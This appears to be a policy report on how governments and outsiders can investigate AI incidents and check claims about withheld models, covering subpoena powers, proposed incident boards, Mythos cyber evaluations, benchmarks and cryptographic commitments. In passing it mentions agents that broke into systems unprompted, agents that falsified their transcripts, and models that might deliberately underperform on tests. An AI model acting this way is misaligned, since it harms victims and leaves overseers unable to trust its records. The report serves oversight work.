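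Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, including their subpoena powers, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Hawley will then lose his chairmanship. Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI with its own subpoena power, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

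In October, without waiting for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. It plans to send others to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios reporting cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC keeps the material it receives confidential, but Congress can ask for it.

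The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law. It can ask whether OpenAI misled customers about safety, but an unreleased prototype has no customers.

No federal agency has a general power to examine such a prototype. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for a 30-day review before release. The bill would not help with a model the developer never intends to release.

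States are adding inspections. California's SB 813, signed in 2026, requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 2028 to assess new frontier models released on the market. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, and Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Auditors could notice that a developer keeps poor logs before anyone needs those logs to investigate an incident. But auditing a company's safeguards is different from investigating what an agent did in a particular incident.

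| Body | What it can demand | Who reads the material | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information, and access to general-purpose models | Officials and appointed experts | Whatever the Commission announces |
| FTC | Documents and testimony relevant to consumer protection | FTC staff, and Congress on request | Usually little, unless the FTC brings a case |
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Members and staff | Whatever members choose to reveal |
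| US court hearing a lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the claims | The judge, lawyers and approved experts | Open hearings and redacted filings |

### Employees who know what to ask for

An investigator can hardly demand the records of a model she has never heard of. An employee can tell her the model's internal name and the week something went wrong. Once she has the logs, her finding can rest on them, and the employee may be able to stay anonymous.

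American law protects such employees only in some cases. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025, and the committee has not yet met to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Building a dangerous model may not violate any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers some reports of catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no rule, but it protects only employees whose job includes managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team might not qualify.

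The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for reports about AI companies. EU whistleblower rules also protect people from retaliation by their employers if they report breaches of the AI Act. Neither helps much if the system is a research prototype that the Act doesn't cover.

### A crash investigator for AI

After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called for better rules on sharing information (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). In September they also proposed a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. They complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*).

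The proposed investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open a case only after an incident that met a defined trigger, and would have to limit its investigation to that incident. A statute would protect certain confidential information, and other agencies would have to avoid duplicating the investigator's work.

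The NTSB's rules offer a possible model for this. Its five members can issue subpoenas and make recommendations but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines help with the technical work because they know the aircraft. The board keeps their lawyers out of the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. Victims can use the underlying facts in a damages suit, but nobody can use the board's report as evidence, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate.

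The board is also not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. A similar rule would suit an agent's reasoning text. Investigators would read all of it and publish the passages that explain the incident, leaving out any commands that another attacker could copy.

Two bills would create something similar. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up a five-member board, which the president would appoint and the Senate confirm, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would have subpoena power and publish its findings. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would put a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.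 Its members would vote on whether to open each case and could not assign liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information and the protection of sensitive material, but no subpoena power.

Subpoena power and independence are good reasons to prefer Markey's version. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board inside the same department had no subpoena power, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Senate confirmation does not fully protect members from dismissal, since President Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB later that year.

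The trigger needs careful drafting because a break-in like the one in the Medicare case, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed for months. Markey's board would examine federal civilian systems and outside ones, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a platform for sharing AI models would count. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. A trigger with those exclusions would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

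The cost depends on how many cases the investigator takes. The NTSB has about 400 staff and received about $140 million in 2024. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, had about a tenth of that, and an AI board could start at the smaller size. It would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Unlike METR's investigators, it should not accept free use of a model from the company under investigation, so it would also have to pay for its own computing.

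Opponents argue that existing law is enough. At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the non-profit Abundance Institute said that people had designed the test environments and started the runs, and that the law could require them to take reasonable care. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, also reports that Representative Eric Burlison objected that rules that take two or three years to write may be out of date by the time they are finished.

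Burlison's objection is stronger against technical standards than against a power to demand records, which would still be useful after the models had changed. Chilson may be right about who is responsible, but a court cannot decide whether a developer took reasonable care until somebody has established what its staff knew and when, and METR's agreed scope left out the company's safeguards. The main federal hacking law is also hard to apply because it requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of these cases no person told the agent to break in.

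A more serious objection is that an official investigator would also keep secrets. It might black out findings to protect a government agency that used the model, as the Air Force may have done with its crash report. The statute should let a judge read the full report and order the release of anything withheld without good reason. It should also entitle victims to a summary specific enough to check against their own logs.

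Congress had passed neither bill by early December. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

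## Testing claims about models that developers withhold

A federal investigator with legal powers could order a developer to demonstrate a withheld model. Without such an investigator, outsiders can check a claim about what the model can do in three ways, each of which proves something different.

The easiest way to test a claim about a withheld model is to inspect what the model has produced. If a developer says its model found a flaw in a program, a programmer can read the program and confirm that the flaw is there. But this doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, or even that this model found the flaw.

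Outsiders can also test the model under controlled access, using it on the developer's premises or servers without receiving a copy. They choose the tasks and count both successes and failures, so they can estimate how often the model succeeds. Their estimate applies only to the version and settings that the developer provided.

Testers can also wait until the developer releases the model or somebody else builds a similar one. Many more people can then test it, but their results come too late for a government that has to decide whether a release is safe.

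### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI said it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

The most famous sample in the announcement was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI labelled it as the best of ten tries, and said the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data. Many newspapers repeated the story without the label, so their readers weren't told about the nine rejected tries.

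OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Between releases it watched for misuse, and researchers at several universities studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. It published the full model on 5 November.

By then others had built their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a model of the same size. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and its scores on standard tests were similar to those OpenAI had reported.

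Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 showed that withholding the model could delay other people by about six months at most. It did not show that GPT-2 was harmless, since a copy of a dangerous model is also dangerous. The better evidence on harm came from OpenAI's partners. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, so the last stage of the release added very little. OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this is weaker evidence because spam written by a good model is hard to recognise. Machine-written spam became common once far better models were on the market, so OpenAI seems to have been right about the kind of misuse but wrong about how much GPT-2 would contribute.

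### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer called another model too dangerous for the public until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company limited the model to about 50 organisations, which would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

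The dispute that followed concerned two skills, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed a leap in both. It reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It also reported that the model had found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but more than 99 per cent of these were still unfixed, so Anthropic would not publish the details. For some of them, Anthropic published digital fingerprints so that readers could later check that it already had the findings in April.

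Anthropic staff put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then assessed whether each reported flaw was real and important. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

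One of the published examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD numbers the data it receives and compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other. If an attacker sends a number about two billion away from the expected range, the subtraction overflows, and the system treats the number as both too low and too high. It then deletes the last entry in a list, tries to add to the list at the place it has just emptied, and crashes.

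In the most striking comparison, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Details in Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic's longer technical document on the model, make this result less impressive. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of complete success fell from 72 to 4.4 per cent.

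### Successes without a count of failures

In Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and asked how often Mythos had reported flaws that did not exist. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the same complaint about false positives. She added, in remarks reprinted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools and that withholding it prevented independent experts from checking its claims.

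The number of attempts affects how strongly published successes support a claim about a model. Suppose a developer publishes three real flaws that its model found. A strong model might find such a flaw in one run out of 10, and a weak model in one run out of 1,000. If the developer ran the model 10,000 times, even the weak model would have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least three. The likelihood ratio would be about 1, so the three flaws would be almost no evidence that the model is strong. If the developer ran it only 30 times, the strong model would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least three, and the weak model about four chances in a million. The likelihood ratio would then be almost 150,000 to 1 in favour of the strong model.

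False alarms determine whether the model is useful. Suppose it reads 10,000 files, of which 100 contain a serious flaw, and it catches 80 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the clean files, it produces 99 false alarms, and 45 per cent of its reports are right. If it flags half the clean files, it produces 4,950 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of its reports are right. The developer could publish the same 80 flaws in both cases, but at an hour per report, one person would need about a month to check all the reports in the first case and two and a half years in the second.

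Anthropic had given some of the missing numbers. Carlini and colleagues said they ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000, and that these runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. False alarms are also easy to catch for many of the flaws, because a standard tool can confirm that the program misuses its memory.

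The severity figures were less informative. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, and to within one level in 98 per cent. These figures measure agreement about severity, not the rate of false positives. The reports had also passed the model's own filter, and Anthropic sent the most serious ones to reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical of the thousands it had not yet checked.

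A larger sample appeared in May. By then Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

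These figures partly address the points Schneier and Khlaaf raised. About one filtered report in eleven was a false alarm, which is few enough for a human team to manage. The figures also suggest that the April sample made the model look more accurate than it was. Reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69 per cent of the real flaws, although the comparison with April's 89 per cent is rough because the April sample may have included flaws that the model had rated as minor. Anthropic estimated from the May sample that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were high or critical. That estimate is reasonable only if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

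The reviewers worked with Anthropic, so the maintainers' decisions are more independent evidence. The maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. The lack of fixes for the other 455 is not evidence that they were false alarms, because maintainers were short of time and most of these flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a fix.

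None of this shows how many flaws the model missed. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reported a test on programs containing 144 known flaws of one kind, which let a user open somebody else's records. Mythos found 20 of them, and about 80 per cent of its reports were right. Fourteen of the 16 other configurations in the comparison found more. Semgrep sells a competing product, scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and could run it only inside Anthropic's own security tool, so the ranking is unreliable. But the count of 20 out of 144 is still a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that software is safe.

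### Reproducing the findings with other models

If ordinary models can find the same flaws as Mythos, Anthropic had less reason to withhold it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small, cheap models the functions (short sections of code) that contained two of the published flaws. All eight spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which lets an attacker take control of a machine over the network. Results varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another came close, and one declared the code safe.

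Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. His models had a lot of help. He had already found the right function for them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around, which is most of the answer.

After publication, a reader suggested showing the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. All six reported a flaw in the broken code every time, but three of them also reported one in the repaired code every time. For those three, a reported flaw in this code had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence that the flaw was there. Only one model was right in every run. Fort published this result himself, and argued that a good system around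 the model would filter out such mistakes.

Two other security companies used methods closer to Anthropic's. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each had eight attempts at the whole file containing each flaw. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models* reports better results from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* adds that Opus 4.6 succeeded on OpenBSD in all three of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

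These experiments show that public models could recognise at least some of the flaws once they were told where to look. In Anthropic's runs, the model had to find the right place among thousands of files, which is much harder. AISLE's stronger evidence comes from its own search of FreeBSD, where it says it found three more vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished scanning. If so, a well-designed system using other models can find things that Mythos missed, though this doesn't show that it would have found everything Mythos did.

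The FreeBSD case also shows that an output does not identify the model that made it. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile blog post, FreeBSD published a fix on 26 March and credited an Anthropic researcher "using Claude". Three days later, another security group used Opus 4.6 to write two working exploits for the same flaw. The group knew about the flaw from FreeBSD's notice, so its success does not refute Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found and exploited the flaw unaided. But a working exploit alone does not show that Mythos was needed to write it.

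### Tests by the AI Security Institute

Unlike Schneier and Khlaaf, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model. Anthropic let it run its own tests, so it could choose the tasks and count every attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

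AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. The model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

Counting only fully completed attempts can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical analysis from May, notes that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling by then, took over the network in 2 of its 10 attempts.

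AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI reports that this checkpoint took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and finished Cooling Tower, a harder simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because every earlier model had failed it.

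The simulated networks were also easy targets. The model started with access to networks that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### How far ahead Mythos was

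Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months). If other models kept to the trend, a typical leading model would have reached the same score by about November 2026, so withholding Mythos gave defenders a head start of months.

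*How good is Mythos?* had put the lead at only 0.75 months. Much of the difference comes from which tests were available and which version of the model was tested. By June, Epoch AI could include AISI's later results and two new tests of exploit writing that were hard enough to separate the best models. On ExploitBench, one of the new tests, Mythos Preview took complete control of the target with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also noticed that people had been using the name Mythos Preview for two different models in their comparisons. Some early scores came from an internal checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. Seven months is the better estimate for the version the partners received, but the interval is wide, so the exact figure is unreliable.

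Most of the tests in the index measure exploit writing, so it is weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities. To measure that, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of Mythos use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several other AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

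| Anthropic's claim | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| Mythos finds real flaws that people had missed for decades | Borne out. Maintainers fixed several, and reviewers confirmed nine in ten of the serious reports they checked |
| It writes exploits much better than earlier models | Borne out by Epoch AI's index and ExploitBench, though the Firefox figure depended on two flaws |
| It has found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws | Probably true, but reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 in open-source software by May, and the rest was an estimate |
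| It finds flaws much better than earlier models | Unclear, because spending on the search rose at the same time |
| Releasing it could have severe consequences | Plausible but untested, because AISI's networks had no defenders |

These results support a temporary restriction better than they support the most alarming descriptions of the model. The evidence of a leap is strongest for producing working exploits, which attackers need. Anthropic may have had other reasons for withholding the model. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. Even if that is true, it doesn't weaken the test results.

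### OpenAI's mathematics model

For some outputs, checking is almost perfect. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not released. The same model was behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A sceptic can check such a proof as follows:

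1. She runs the file through Lean, which accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved.
2. She asks Lean to list the proof's assumptions, in case the author has assumed the result or left a gap.
3. She reads the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it means what the manuscript's title claims. Lean cannot do this for her, because it does not know what the author intended to prove.

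If a program verifies the proof, the theorem is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The person checking it doesn't need access to the model and doesn't have to trust OpenAI. Nobody can check a claim about a dangerous system as thoroughly, because no program can confirm that a model "is dangerous".

However, the same independence means that the proof reveals almost nothing about the model. Lean would accept the proof even if a mathematician at OpenAI had suggested the key idea. The Next Web reported that one of the results, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a particular family of geometric objects, did not follow the standard procedure. Readers could not have learnt this from the proof itself. A correct proof also does not show how often the model fails. The 722 manuscripts would be much more impressive if the model had attempted 1,000 problems than if it had attempted 100,000.

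Some of the results in the manuscripts OpenAI released have formal proofs, which outsiders can rerun. OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors, so they remain claims until mathematicians have read them, which could take years for the longest ones. The figure of 722 counts manuscripts, not theorems that other mathematicians have accepted.

Mathematicians with controlled access to the model could answer the questions that the proofs leave open. They could choose 50 unpublished problems, give them to the model on OpenAI's servers with no employee involved, and count how many correct proofs it returned within a week. OpenAI could not improve the resulting success rate by choosing what to publish.

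### Which model answered

Even a released model can be hard to test if another model sometimes answers in its place. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Automatic filters checked each request for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models before it reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal for flagged requests unless they asked for Opus 4.8 as a substitute.

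How a tester counted those cases could greatly change the result. Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, the combined score was 93.18 per cent, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56 per cent, which ranked 94th. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 can answer science questions, because the first includes another model's answers and the second marks Fable 5 wrong on questions it might have answered correctly.

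Leaving out the flagged questions doesn't solve the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the filters intervened in about 35 per cent of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed by itself, but these may have been easier or harder than the rest. The most useful report would give the score on the tasks the model completed by itself, the score with substitutes, and the share of tasks that the filters diverted. A signed record from the developer's hardware could in principle show which model produced each answer, but these testers had to rely on Anthropic's logs.

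Which version to test depends on the question. A customer wants to know what the filtered product can do, but a regulator worried about theft of the weights needs to know what the model can do without filters, because a thief would run it without them. Testing the public Fable 5 therefore reveals little about the danger of Mythos 5, and may reveal nothing in the flagged subjects.

Testers may also need to keep their questions secret from developers. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests, declined to run its private set because a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them. A controlled-access agreement should settle in advance who may keep the test questions as well as who may keep the model.

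### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A success proves that a model can do something at least once, provided nobody helped it. A failure is harder to interpret, because filters may have blocked the model or the tester may have had a weaker version than she thought. Some researchers also worry that a model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

More often, the test understates what the model can do. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, which used different supporting software. Someone who saw only Semgrep's result might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. In its August test, Semgrep ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with three sets of supporting software. With the best set, the model found 6.5 times as large a share of the known flaws as with the worst.

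Chance also affects the results. A model that could finish Cooling Tower in a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Ten failures were therefore good evidence that a model could not finish it reliably in that set-up, but not that it could never finish it. This matters because an attacker who can try 100 times may need only one success to break in.

A test that finds nothing is only as reassuring as its chance of detecting what it was looking for, as with Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins. A developer can lower that chance by restricting the test. Testers can estimate the chance of detection by giving the same test to a model known to have the ability, or by including easier tasks that the model being tested should certainly pass. If it fails the easier tasks too, something is probably wrong with the test.

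### A panel to decide whether a model is AGI

The claim with the most money at stake was that a developer had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its earlier contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board alone could decide when the company had reached AGI, and that decision would have cut Microsoft off from later technology. Under an agreement announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first.

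Asking a panel of experts was a sound idea, because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration and Microsoft stood to lose, so neither could judge it fairly. But the announcement did not explain who would choose the experts, what test they would apply or whether they could examine a model before its release. Without access, they would have had to judge from outputs that OpenAI selected. Even with access, two honest panels could have seen the same results and disagreed, because the definition referred to most economically valuable work, which no test covers.

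The companies do not appear to have named any members, and the panel has since lost most of its purpose. In April 2026 they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft do not depend on its technological progress. The payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and these limits are much easier to verify than AGI.

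## Cryptographic and hardware proof about a hidden system

An outsider usually has to trust that the developer connected the right model for a test on its servers, and that nobody has edited a transcript. Cryptography and special hardware can replace part of that trust with checks that other people can repeat. But these tools prove statements about files and computations, while an inquiry usually has to establish facts about an event, such as who attacked a company in July.

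### Fixing a file with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint under a modern function such as SHA-3. A party can therefore commit to a secret file now and reveal it later:

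1. It adds a long random number to the file.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes only the hash.
3. When it no longer needs secrecy, it reveals the file and the number.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose a developer commits to a "yes" or "no" answer about whether an employee ordered an attack. Without the random number, anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

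If the hashes match, the file has not changed since the developer published the hash. Readers still have to trust the hash function and whoever recorded the date. A match doesn't show that the contents are true, because a developer can publish the hash of a forged transcript as easily as that of a genuine one. It also doesn't show that the developer published hashes for every relevant file.

### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed flaws

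When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of vulnerability reports and exploits that they could not yet reveal. The hidden files included attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. The team promised to reveal each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner, and conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of the 15 it has revealed.

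In May the company added a public ledger with one hash for each finding it had reported or planned to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), while the company's models had produced 37,966 possible findings, so fewer than one in five had a hash. An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw. It names the project only when the period for keeping the flaw secret ends, and readers can then download the underlying document and check it against the hash.

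Anthropic gives no total for opened entries, but Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, has counted them from outside. In June the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, and ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). After an update in late August it had 2,736 entries, including 202 for fixed flaws and 245 that had been withdrawn (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). If the fixed flaws were the opened ones, Anthropic had opened about 7 per cent of the entries.

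A low share is not suspicious by itself, because maintainers need time to fix flaws. The withdrawals are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry may be withdrawn because the finding was wrong, somebody already knew about the flaw, or an edit to the document changed its hash. Anthropic says it never removes a hash. This is a good rule because a developer could otherwise commit to a thousand guesses, reveal the ten that turned out to be right and delete the rest.

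The dates are the ledger's main weakness. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. An outsider can only be sure that a hash existed by the day somebody else saw it, although a mirrored copy of the page from May claimed that a finding's "existence and commitment date can be proved". *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, recorded on 23 May that the page claimed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. That is independent evidence of the total, but it doesn't show when any particular hash was made.

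The date matters most when somebody else has already fixed the flaw. Garrity found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A hash made public before the patch would show that Anthropic found the flaw without the patch's help. If the only evidence of an earlier discovery is Anthropic's own records, a sceptic can reply that its model may have read the patch. Anthropic could settle this by sending each hash to an independent timestamping service on the day it finds the flaw.

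The documents also don't list the model's name as a standard field. The ledger covers flaws found by several Claude models, so an opened entry may show that Anthropic knew about a flaw by a certain date without showing that Mythos found it.

Anthropic doesn't list a random number among the contents either, but this probably does little harm, because each document contains a long technical description that outsiders could hardly guess word for word.

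### Hashing logs as they grow

A developer can also protect transcripts by hashing each new entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that the latest hash depends on the whole log. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, the developer cannot later change or remove an old entry without causing a mismatch with the hashes already sent.

A hash cannot restore deleted data. OpenAI erased the agents' June messages before the Hugging Face attack. A hash of those messages would have let investigators check a surviving copy, but they could not have used it to recover the text. Hashing also preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones, so it would not have corrected the transcripts that the agents had falsified. And a log cannot show an action that the software never recorded.

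### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some chips can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran.

Beresford (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposes using these chips to test a secret model with secret questions. A test could run as follows:

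1. The developer supplies the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor supplies the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
2. The chip loads everything into protected memory and hashes it.
3. The model answers the questions, and the marking code computes a score.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes and the score, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
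5. The auditor publishes the statement in a public register, where anyone can check the signature.

The method hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. This would remove the ARC Prize Foundation's reason for not running its private tests on Claude Fable 5. The prototype tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model with public weights, so it shows that the method can work but not that a developer would accept it for its most valuable model.

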